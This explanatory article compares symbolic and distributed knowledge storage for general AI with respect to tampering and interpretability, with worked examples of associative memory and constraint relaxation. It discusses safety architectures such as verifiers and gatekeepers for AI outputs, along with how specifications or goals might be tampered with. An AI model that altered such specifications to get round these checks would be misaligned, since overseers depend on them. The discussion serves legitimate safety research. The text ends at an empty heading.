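# Distributed and symbolic knowledge in artificial general intelligence: resistance to tampering and interpretability

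## Two ways for a machine to store what it knows

Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines store what they know. Most systems rely on one of two forms. An explicit (or symbolic) representation consists of separate statements built from discrete symbols, such as "Paris is in France", each stored in its own place. A distributed representation consists of numbers, usually a great many. Each item of knowledge depends on many of these numbers, and each number contributes to many items. Expert systems, which imitated a specialist's judgment in fields such as medical diagnosis, stored explicit statements. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, store most of what they know in distributed form.

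People who want to build a generally intelligent machine have long argued about whether it should store knowledge in distributed or symbolic form, partly because the choice affects two practical worries. Somebody might change the machine's knowledge or goals without its owners' consent, and nobody may be able to interpret its contents.

### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine whose abilities span the range of human thinking instead of a single task. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) counts an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. The paper scores systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people. A system can have one of these qualities without the other. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives the examples of a pocket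 calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

Whether AGI exists depends on who is defining it. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that it had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expressed a similar view. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. For storage, a system's breadth matters more than whether it is called AGI. A general system has to hold knowledge about nearly everything, including matters its designers never thought of, so a storage scheme that works well for one hospital department may not work for a general system.

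### Statements and rules, weights and activations

A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as "Oslo is in Norway". An inference rule derives new propositions from existing ones. For example, one rule might say that if X is in Y, and Y is in Z, then X is in Z. Given "Oslo is in Norway" and "Norway is in Europe", a program with that rule can conclude that Oslo is in Europe, even if nobody typed that in. Because the variables X, Y and Z can stand for any place, this one rule covers every city and country in the store. Propositions and rules, together with a program that draws conclusions from them, make up a knowledge base.

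A neural network works by arithmetic instead. It consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. An input enters as a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the products and passes the results to further units, layer after layer, until it produces an output. The numbers that pass through the units are called activations. Training sets the weights by comparing the network's output with the desired output on a very large number of examples and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

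After training, the weights normally stay fixed while the activations change with every input. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds both kinds of memory in the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Its attention layers build a short-term memory of the current text, such as the name of a person the user has just introduced, which the system discards once it has finished. Its feed-forward layers hold lasting associations from training, such as the name of a celebrity. Here, "what the system knows" means the lasting kind unless the context shows otherwise.

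The two designs have a similar structure. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, separates a system's model, which holds information about some domain, from the inference procedure that uses it. In a knowledge base, the model is the set of statements and rules, and the procedure is logical deduction. In a neural network, the model is the weights, and the procedure is the arithmetic that computes an output from an input.

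### One place for each item, or many

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways for a network to represent things. The simplest is a local representation, which gives each thing its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. Unlike a filing cabinet, which keeps a copy of every document, a distributed memory does not keep inactive patterns anywhere. The network re-creates a pattern when a suitable cue comes in, because earlier learning adjusted the connection strengths to make that possible. Since every connection helps store many patterns, nobody can point to the spot where a particular memory is stored.

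Symbolic systems usually store each fact in one place, and neural networks usually spread facts across many weights. But a neural network can also store knowledge locally, as d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) note in *Neurosymbolic AI*. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes a recent example, a model whose weights the language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote line by line, without training. Each of its memories is one written fact. The vector that addresses a fact has about seven non-zero entries out of 3,368, one entry per concept, so the vectors for two facts seldom overlap. In an ordinary transformer, the corresponding vectors are dense and overlap, and recalling one memory brings in traces of others.

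Hinton and colleagues expected a large distributed system to have separate modules for very different kinds of content, with knowledge spread out only within each module. They thought it more useful to see distributed representation as one way of implementing schemes such as semantic networks, which store concepts as labelled nodes with labelled links, and warned against treating it as a rival to them. They also thought that implementing such schemes this way added capabilities of its own.

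### Three facts, stored twice

Take three statements, two of them true and one false, and let +1 mean "true" and −1 mean "false". The explicit form is a table:

| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 |
| Rome is in Spain | −1 |
| Oslo is in Norway | +1 |

To answer a question, a program finds the matching row and returns its value. Nothing in the Oslo row depends on the Rome row.

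The distributed form needs the idea of a key. Zhong and colleagues explain it with a traveller who has seen the Eiffel Tower in Paris: afterwards "Paris" acts as a key that brings back the Eiffel Tower, the value. In the present example the value is simply +1 or −1, and each statement has a key made of four numbers:

- Paris is in France: k1 = ½(1, 1, 1, 1)
- Rome is in Spain: k2 = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)
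- Oslo is in Norway: k3 = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)

The machine stores a fact by multiplying its key by its value and adding the result to a running total, w, which is a list of four weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris: +1 × k1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Rome: −1 × k2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Oslo: +1 × k3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Total: w** | **0.5** | **1.5** | **−0.5** | **0.5** |

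The memory keeps only the bottom row. To recall a fact, multiply each weight by the number in the same position of the key and add up the four products. Mathematicians call the result a dot product and write it w·k:

- w·k1 = ½(0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so "Paris is in France" is true.
- w·k2 = ½(0.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5) = −1, so "Rome is in Spain" is false.
- w·k3 = ½(0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 1, so "Oslo is in Norway" is true.

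All three answers are correct, and each uses all four weights. The second weight is 1.5 because all three facts happened to push it upwards, but no one could infer Paris, Rome or Oslo from that number alone. Changing any one weight would affect all three answers.

Recall is exact because the keys are orthogonal, meaning the dot product of any two different keys is 0. The dot product of each key with itself is 1, so when k1 comes in, the Paris term contributes its full value and the other two contribute nothing. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces this construction to the "correlation matrix memory" that Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972. In Kohonen's version the values are lists of numbers, so the weights form a grid instead of a single row.

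Four weights allow at most four mutually orthogonal keys. The fourth, ½(1, −1, −1, 1), is still unused, and the memory returns 0 for it, neither true nor false, as it should for a statement that nobody has stored. Any further key must overlap with at least one of these four. For example, ½(1, 1, 1, −1) has a dot product of ½ with each of the three stored keys, so the memory returns ½ − ½ + ½ = ½, a weak "true" for a statement that was never stored.

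Hinton and colleagues observe that leakage between stored items is called interference when the items are unrelated and generalisation when they are alike. Interference is harmful, but generalisation is usually welcome. For example, a person who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas do too. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) stresses the harm and argues that any design that superimposes facts in shared weights will give blended answers for similar keys.

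How much overlap a memory can tolerate depends on what counts as a correct answer. Zhong and colleagues calculate that for random keys, the ratio of noise to signal grows in proportion to the number of stored pairs divided by the key length. Recalling the value itself accurately therefore requires the key length to be at least about the number of stored pairs. Barnfield and colleagues require only that the right answer score higher than every wrong one. For a d by d grid of weights with random keys and targets, they prove that in large memories this is possible for n associations when d² is above 2n log n, and impossible when it is below. When d is 1,000, the grid has a million weights and the formula allows tens of thousands of associations, compared with the thousand that orthogonal keys would permit.

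The toy is more like a trained network than it looks. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a theorem by Kazuki Irie and colleagues about linear layers, the multiply-and-add stages in nearly all neural networks. A linear layer trained by the usual error-reducing procedure gives the same outputs as a memory that has stored a key and a value at every training step. But the values in that memory are error signals, whereas the toy's are verdicts on statements about cities. The toy also stores every fact with the same strength, which training does not do. In the simplified setting that *Optimizing Large Language Models with Chained LMOs* (2026) discusses, each fact is stored with a weight proportional to how often it occurs, unless the training method corrects for this.

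### Knowledge and goals

A system also needs a goal, which is different from a fact about the world. A delivery robot with a wrong map fails to reach the right address, but a robot whose destination has been changed goes to the wrong address even if its map is good.

Goals, like knowledge, can be explicit or not. Molina lists the explicit kinds. Some are conditions to reach, such as a car's destination, which the car can drop on arrival. Others are conditions to maintain indefinitely, such as a thermostat's temperature range. Still others are preferences, such as keeping travel time short, which rank the options and are never completed. A designer can write any of these goals as a statement and later replace it without changing the system's knowledge of roads or rooms.

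Other systems go straight from situation to action. A network trained to steer may behave as if staying in its lane were its goal, although no entry in it reads "stay in lane". The engineers gave the objective to the training procedure, but as Molina notes, it remains implicit in the trained model. An observer has to infer it from behaviour, or from the weights if that proves possible. Many current systems are mixed. The user of a language model writes a goal in plain words, while the model's tendency to pursue that goal, and the limits on what it will do to achieve it, lie in the weights.

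### What "robust to tampering" can mean

Tampering is a deliberate change to a system's knowledge or goals, made without its owners' consent. People who call a form of storage robust against tampering may mean any of three properties. Damage tolerance is how little the system's behaviour changes when it loses random parts or noise corrupts them. Edit resistance is how hard it is for someone who understands the system to make a specific change. Tamper evidence is how easily someone can notice the change afterwards.

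An office that keeps three copies of its price list can lose one in a flood and still have its prices. The copies don't stop a clerk with a key to the cupboard from altering them, but if the clerk alters only one, a colleague who compares all three will find the mismatch.

Distributed memories are considered robust mainly because they tolerate damage, but this does not make them resistant to deliberate edits. Random faults in many weights push an answer in different directions and partly cancel, whereas an informed editor can make many small changes that all push it the same way. Ordinary learning is a benign version of this process. Hinton and colleagues describe how slight changes to a very large number of weights add up for the item being stored and mostly cancel for unrelated items. If a memory can store a new fact this way without losing the old ones, anyone who can write to it has some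 ability to change its contents selectively.

Resistance to tampering depends as much on access as on the form of storage. A table of plain sentences on a locked disk resists editing better than a billion weights on an unlocked one. Evidence of tampering can also come from outside the representation. A checksum, a short number computed from a whole file, will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file, whether it holds sentences or weights. It helps reveal edits but doesn't make them harder to make. Damage tolerance may even make tampering harder to detect, since a system that behaves almost normally after losing some of its parts gives its owners few signs that anything has happened.

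### What "interpretable" can mean

The word "interpretable" has caused at least as much confusion. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and argued that the word covered several ideas. Some concern transparency, or how a model works. A model is "simulatable" if a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and "decomposable" if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. "Algorithmic transparency" concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it settles on a single solution. Other ideas concern post-hoc explanations, which may be useful without showing how the model reached its answer. Lipton suspected that people often explain their own decisions in this way.

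When comparing forms of storage, it helps to distinguish three goals: finding out what a given part of a system stands for, tracing how a particular answer arises, and proving that the system has some property for every input. The first two are close to Lipton's decomposability and simulatability. Proof goes further than his algorithmic transparency because it can concern the finished system. For example, it could guarantee that no combination of symptoms will lead a medical program to recommend a drug to a patient who is allergic to it.

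The three-fact example shows that a system can have some of these properties without the others. In the table, a person who reads English can tell what each row stands for (setting aside what ties the word "Paris" to the city). In the distributed memory, no weight stands for anything in particular. At least at this size, though, anyone can trace an answer completely, since it takes four multiplications and a sum, and can also prove limits on the output. For any key of length 1, including keys that nobody has ever tried, the output must lie between −√3 and √3, because the list w has length √3. In a knowledge base with a million rules, every rule could be legible while the chain of rules behind an answer is too long for anyone to follow.

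Hinton and colleagues had a related doubt about networks that people wire by hand with one labelled unit per concept, which seem easier to understand. They wrote that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behaviour depends mainly on the pattern of influences among all the units.

### The supposed trade-off

According to the usual claims about the two forms, a designer must choose between a system that is hard to tamper with and one that is easy to inspect. Explicit statements are said to be readable, because they use the same symbols that people use, but brittle, because they fail sharply on cases slightly outside those their writers had in mind. Anyone who can read them can also find the line to alter. Distributed weights are said to survive damage and cope with unfamiliar input, but nobody can read them. This trade-off depends on loose senses of "tamper" and "inspect",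 and both forms have been called brittle. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb report that researchers hoped neural networks would cure the brittleness of symbolic systems, but also that critics call deep neural networks brittle because small deliberate changes to an input can mislead them.

There are four main positions on how a general intelligence should store what it knows. The explicit position is that it should keep its knowledge, and above all its goals, as statements that people can read and check. The distributed position is that only knowledge spread over many learned weights can be broad and resilient enough, and that this either justifies the opacity or leaves it as a problem for later research. The sceptical position is that symbols are no more readable than learned weights. Lipton partly supports this view, remarking that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural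 network. Supporters of the combined position, including d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, favour neurosymbolic systems, in which neural networks do the learning and explicit statements or rules do at least part of the reasoning.

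## The case for storing knowledge as explicit statements

The idea of storing knowledge as explicit statements is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In November 1958, at a symposium in Teddington, England, John McCarthy presented "Programs with Common Sense", published in 1959. It proposed the advice taker, a program that people could instruct by telling it things. McCarthy and Minsky described the plan at the time as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. Ordinary programs consist of imperative sentences, which are commands such as "add these two numbers". A declarative sentence states a fact or a wish and leaves the machine to work out what to do.

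McCarthy's example was a trip to the airport. The program starts with statements such as "I am at my desk", "my desk is at home" and "my car is at home", plus rules about where one can walk and where one can drive. The goal of being at the airport is stored as another statement, and from all of these the program should deduce that the first step is to walk to the car. McCarthy thought people could improve such a program merely by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of how it worked or what it already contained.

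In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. Such a system is a machine that combines symbols into expressions and can create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. "Sufficient" means that a large enough symbol system, suitably organised, could be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. A designer who wants readable storage needs only the sufficiency claim. The necessity claim, even if true, would not guarantee that anyone could read the symbols.

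By 2020 most researchers had turned to learning from data. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) urged them to return to explicit knowledge, internal models and reasoning, combined with neural networks. He based one argument on an old experiment in which a simple network had to return binary numbers unchanged. When tested on 1111, the network typically returned 1110, because it had been trained only on even numbers, which end in 0. A person sees the rule "return x, whatever x is", which also covers odd numbers.

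Marcus also showed that the language model GPT-2 lost track of clothes left at a dry cleaner's. Today's models handle such questions easily, so these lapses are no longer good evidence against neural networks in general. But the case for explicit storage also depends on what people can do about a system's wrong answers, not only on how often it is right.

### How a knowledge base answers a question

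Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's knowledge base whether the antibiotic azithromycin is unsafe for a patient named Ada. The knowledge base contains the first three lines below, and the program derives the fourth.

| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada is allergic to penicillins | Ada's medical record |
| 2 | Azithromycin is a penicillin | Drug list |
| 3 | If a person is allergic to a class of drugs, and a drug belongs to that class, then the drug is unsafe for that person | Hospital rule |
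| 4 | Azithromycin is unsafe for Ada | Lines 1, 2 and 3 |

No stored fact answers the question, so the program searches for a rule whose conclusion has the right form and finds line 3. It fills in Ada as the person and azithromycin as the drug. It then has to establish that Ada is allergic to some class of drugs and that azithromycin belongs to that class. Line 1 meets the first condition, with penicillins as the class, and line 2 meets the second. The program then adds line 4 and records which lines it used.

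This procedure works backwards from the question. Other programs work forwards from the facts, or look for a contradiction. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives an example of the last method. Lenat had led the Cyc project since the 1980s, and its staff wrote tens of millions of common-sense statements by hand. The question is whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this with statements such as "people love their children" and "taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment". After about half a dozen steps it reaches a contradiction, so it concludes that the person is smiling. Those steps also explain the conclusion to anyone who asks why.

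### Finding the false statement and withdrawing its consequences

Line 4 of the hospital example is wrong because azithromycin is a macrolide, not a penicillin. A pharmacist who doubts the answer can trace line 4 back to the three lines it was derived from and check each one. The allergy is real and the rule is sound, so the error must be in line 2. Line 2 came from the drug list, so the pharmacist knows to look there for similar mistakes.

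Deleting line 2 leaves line 4 in the store, along with anything the program derived from line 4, such as a recommendation to give Ada a different antibiotic. Truth maintenance, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, removes them. For each derived statement, the program keeps a list of justifications, each a set of statements that together support it. When someone withdraws a statement, the program cancels every justification that includes it. The program then withdraws any derived statement that has no justification left, and repeats the process for whatever depended on that statement. In Ada's case, it withdraws line 4 and then the recommendation.

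Suppose the program had also derived line 4 from Ada's heart condition and a rule about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. That second justification doesn't use line 2, so line 4 stays, as it should. Doyle's program also kept withdrawn statements on file, marked as out of use, so that it could restore them if their support came back.

Lenat and Marcus go further for critical applications, where they think the system may need to notify people if new information overturns an answer they received. To do this, the system must record who received each answer and what the answer rested on. The four-weight memory described earlier records neither. Someone who knows a fact's key can subtract that fact from the total, but the total doesn't show which conclusions people have already drawn from that fact.

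### Rules that hold most of the time

Almost everything in Cyc is true only by default. For example, most parents smile at their child's first step, but not all do. Lenat and Marcus therefore describe Cyc's conclusions as arguments instead of proofs. Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and uses further rules to choose between them, for instance by favoring a specific argument over a general one. In their example, Fred is a Spaniard, and most Spaniards speak Spanish at home. But Fred lives in Vitoria, where most residents supposedly speak Basque at home, so Cyc chooses the conclusion that Fred does too. In reality, most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home, so the chosen argument is wrong, but anyone who knows the city can identify the false premise.

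People can read and check an argument made of explicit statements, but that doesn't make it reliable. Long chains of defaults are risky even when every step is reasonable. Cyc often produces arguments of about a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, a hundred-step argument would hold only 37% of the time.

Expressiveness also conflicts with speed. A language rich enough to express what one person believes another person wants makes general-purpose reasoning extremely slow. Many symbolic systems therefore use a simpler language that can't express everything people can say. Cyc keeps the rich language but also stores many statements in special forms suited to its more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. One module works out chains of location in advance, so Cyc can conclude in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Lenat disclosed that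 the team had switched off Cyc's general theorem prover about a decade earlier, after more than a million queries in a row had timed out.

This complicates the claim that people can correct a knowledge base one statement at a time. An editor may change one readable sentence, but the program then has to update every copy of it and every table computed from it. Truth maintenance can do this only if the program has kept track of all those copies and tables.

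### The safety argument

People who favour explicit storage on safety grounds do so mainly because they can inspect the knowledge, correct it item by item and reason about it formally. Lenat and Marcus illustrate the value of inspection with a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer. ChatGPT cited an article in a real journal by people who had published there, but the article did not exist. In a knowledge base, the source is part of the record from which the program derived the answer, so the program did use that source, even if it is a bad one.

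Formal reasoning can cover cases that nobody has tested. If the hospital's program has only one rule for issuing prescriptions, and that rule excludes every drug on the patient's list of unsafe drugs, an engineer can prove that the program will never prescribe a listed drug. The proof doesn't show that the lists are right, though, and a mistake like line 2 could leave a dangerous drug off a patient's list.

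The same reasons apply to goals, perhaps with more force. Lenat and Marcus want an AI's current ethical principles to be open to inspection by everyone it affects. They expect most of the principles to change over time and differ between contexts, but they list this openness among the very few that should never change. Publishing the principles would provide tamper evidence, since anyone could compare today's list with yesterday's, but it would add little edit resistance, since readable statements are easy to find and alter.

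### Restricting how a system is built

Another argument comes from security engineering. A complex product is usually more secure if its builders limit the methods they use than if they build it by any method that works and try to secure it afterwards.

If a programming language allows only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, every program in it finishes, and nobody has to study a particular program to know this. Without such a limit, it can be extremely hard to tell whether even a tiny program will finish. One such program takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. According to the Collatz conjecture, it always reaches 1, but mathematicians have worked on the conjecture for decades without finding a proof. A designer who needs guarantees should choose methods that never produce systems this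 hard to analyze. Training a network with 175 billion weights does not meet this standard, because nothing in the procedure rules such systems out.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds agrees that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He therefore expects less from formal verification in AI, while supporters of restricted construction see the same limit as a reason to build a different kind of system.

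The restriction can apply to single statements. In *The Road to General Intelligence*, Swan, Nivel and colleagues (2022) consider traditional symbolic AI too rigid for a noisy world and want a system to learn what its symbols mean. But they also want strong typing, which limits the kinds of thing an expression can combine. Lenat and Marcus report an error that such typing could catch. When asked to translate a question about touching a blue object into Cyc's language, the language model GPT-3 produced a formula in which the thing doing the touching was a date. If the language allowed only physical things to touch something, a program could reject this formula before using it.

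It is less clear how far the restrictions must reach. Restricting only the code that trains a large neural network would achieve little, because that code can be short and readable while what the network learns is neither. A more modest proposal keeps the system's goals separate and legible but accepts an opaque model of the world, on the grounds that a very capable system will understand things that people don't. But a goal such as "do not harm patients" depends on recognising patients and harm, and in this design the opaque model would do the recognising.

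### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The most developed safety proposal along these lines does not require the AI itself to be readable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose surrounding it with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically what would happen as a result of the AI's outputs.
- A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable.
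- A verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. The world model covers the vehicle, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. The specification is a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority. The car can still use neural networks for perception and steering, as long as the verifier can show that the system as a whole obeys the rulebook in the scenarios that the model covers. They note that Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver of 1961 was arguably the first system with this three-part design.

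Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. A world model can be a black-box simulator trained on data (level 1), a causal model fully audited by human experts (level 3) or a model proved consistent with the laws of physics (level 4). Specifications range from nothing to a complete account of everything people might want. A level 4 specification is a logical formula in which neural networks interpret some of the concepts. This is one answer to the problem of recognising harm, though it is partly opaque. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and they consider only levels 8 and above strong enough.

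Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a readable world model should be easier to get than a readable AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well. A person could check that every move is legal without understanding why the program chose it. But chess has complete rules, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that only experience will show in which other fields the world model is simpler than the AI.

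A proof found by an AI can be too long for anyone to read, but a separate program checks it. That program can be as short as a few hundred lines of code written by people, and anyone who trusts that code doesn't need to trust the AI.

### The proof and the world

A proof of this kind covers only the model of the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to collect. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs about the software had left out.

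One of several replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that the model should include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps if the model is right. The system should then be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but only about 37% for 1,000. The formula accounts for doubt about the model by weakening the guarantee, but someone still has to find a credible value for ε.

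Nobody can predict human behaviour closely, so they suggest that the model list a range of things people might do and that the verifier require safety in every case. This avoids having to estimate how likely each action is, but it could be very restrictive. For example, a car that must be safe whatever pedestrians do might not be allowed to drive at all.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models of the world are possible. But the AI's model might be accurate without being something people could audit. Their more convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model lets others challenge those assumptions. It also lets a system check them as it runs. For example, a car could monitor whether conditions still match its model and, if they don't, hand control to a simpler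 backup that follows a smaller set of safety rules. Writing assumptions down and checking them makes errors easier to notice, but it doesn't guarantee that what is proved about the model is true of the world.

An advocate of provable safety, replying to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepted most of Dickson's specific points but reached a different conclusion. The advocate conceded that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles, but expected the following decade to bring much more powerful adversaries and AI systems with much greater mathematical ability.

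### What became of the programme

Dalrymple had a chance to try the idea as director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in important industries. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

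Mathematical ability did improve quickly, and that changed the plan. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning for the programme because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

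In 2026, Nora Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems controlled by software. The programme was based on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had proved this false. In the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and was due to end in late 2027.

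ARIA still supports formal verification. Its *Funded projects* page lists some theory teams as closed but others as active, including one on world models at the University of Bristol. A rolling call on its *Safeguarded AI* page also invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, under clearly stated assumptions. A separate team would then try to break each system.

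The method suits software because engineers can define precisely what a program should do. Ammann cites a good precedent, an American military research programme in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. This is solid evidence for verified components in a well-defined role, but much weaker evidence for a general AI whose actions affect hospitals, markets or the climate, which is what the original programme was meant to bring closer.

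As AI makes long proofs easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Anyone who tampered with a specification could obtain a valid proof of the wrong property, so the specifications, the most readable part of the system, would also need the most protection.

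## The case for spreading knowledge over many weights

When a system stores a goal as a single statement, anyone who alters that statement changes everything the system does in pursuit of the goal. Supporters of distributed storage want no single item to matter that much. Their case comes from connectionism, a 1980s movement that modelled the mind as a network of simple units that influence one another, rather than as a program that applies one rule after another.

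James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton argued for spreading knowledge over many weights in "The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing" (1986). They observed that people usually have to meet many demands at once, none of them decisive. Someone reaching for an object on a cluttered desk, for example, has to allow for its shape, the things in the way and the position of their own arm. They also described a small network that held facts about the members of two fictional gangs. A description with one wrong detail could still bring up the right person, because the correct details outweighed the wrong one, whereas a program that required an exact match would have found nobody.

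In 1988 Paul Smolensky distinguished hard constraints from soft ones. A hard constraint, such as "never give penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it", has consequences on its own, but other constraints can outweigh a soft one, so only the whole set of soft constraints implies anything. Smolensky described a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit. It contained no statement of Ohm's law, but given a well-posed question and enough time, it would behave as if it were applying the law. With less time or an inconsistent question, its answers would get worse gradually, whereas the expert systems of the day tended to fail abruptly.

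### How a network settles on an answer

Connectionists call the basic procedure constraint relaxation. In a simplified example based on McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading, a program receives the letters W, O and R followed by a smudge that could be K or R. Its three units represent the claims "the last letter is K", "the last letter is R" and "the word is WORK". Each unit is +1 if the program currently accepts the claim and −1 if it rejects it.

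| Constraint | Strength |
|---|---|
| K and R exclude each other | −1 between K and R |
| K fits the word WORK | +2 between K and WORK |
| R does not fit the word WORK | −2 between R and WORK |
| The smudge looks a little like R | +1 for R |
| The other three letters are clear | +3 for WORK |

A single number, the energy, measures how badly the current set of claims violates the constraints:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − Σ bᵢsᵢ

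Here sᵢ is the state of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the constraint between units i and j (counting each pair once), and bᵢ is the direct evidence for unit i. Lower energy means a better fit.

In each update, the program picks a unit and adds up the influences on it: hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ + bᵢ. The unit becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose the program first judges each claim on its direct evidence alone, so it accepts R and WORK and rejects K. The influences on K are −1 from R and +2 from WORK, which total +1, so K becomes +1. The total for R is now −1 − 2 + 1 = −2, so R becomes −1.

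| | K | R | WORK | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| After updating K | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| After updating R | +1 | −1 | +1 | −7 |

Further updates change nothing, so the program reads the word as WORK. This reading conflicts with the evidence that the smudge looks like R, but weak constraints don't all have to hold. The result can also withstand small errors in the strengths. If the link between K and WORK were 1.5 instead of 2, the program would still produce the same reading.

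John Hopfield showed in 1982 that a network like this always settles if influences are equal in both directions and units update one at a time, because every switch lowers the energy by 2|hᵢ|. But it may not settle on the best answer. If the program had started by rejecting WORK as well as K, it would have stayed there, at an energy of −3, because no single switch would have lowered the energy. Adding some randomness and slowly reducing it helps a network escape such states, but takes longer.

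### Can a network represent who loves whom?

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that such networks left out the structure of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain in a symbol system, since both thoughts consist of the same symbols in a different arrangement. A network with one unit for each whole thought could have a unit for the first thought and none for the second. A network with separate units for John, Mary and loving would activate the same three units for both thoughts, so the active units would not show who loves whom.

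Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could not explain thinking unless its representations were built from simpler parts, but that a network with such representations would merely be a way of building a symbol system. They also argued, correctly, that damage tolerance was no reason to give up symbols, since a computer can spread the contents of its memory over many physical parts and still process symbols. Error-correcting memory, for example, protects ordinary files by storing extra digits from which a computer can reconstruct lost ones.

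Smolensky replied that a network can represent structure by combining each person with a role. Let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1), and let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying every number for a person by every number for that person's role gives a grid of four numbers. Adding the two grids gives the whole thought:

| Thought | First row | Second row |
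|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1.4, 0.2 | −0.2, 1.4 |
| Mary loves John | 1.4, 0.2 | 0.2, −1.4 |

The dot product of each row with (0.6, 0.8) identifies the lover. The first thought gives (1, 1), which is John, and the second gives (1, −1), which is Mary. This is the same arithmetic as Kohonen's grid memory, with the role as the key and the person as the value.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that the grid doesn't actually contain John as a part, and that nothing forces a network to use such a scheme. The second objection matters for explaining why human thought is always structured this way. An engineer only needs to know that a network can do it, and today's language models easily tell the two sentences apart.

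A person needs the role vectors to make sense of the four numbers in Smolensky's grid. Someone who has them can read the thought exactly, and can also subtract John and put someone else in his place.

### Two designs for a general intelligence

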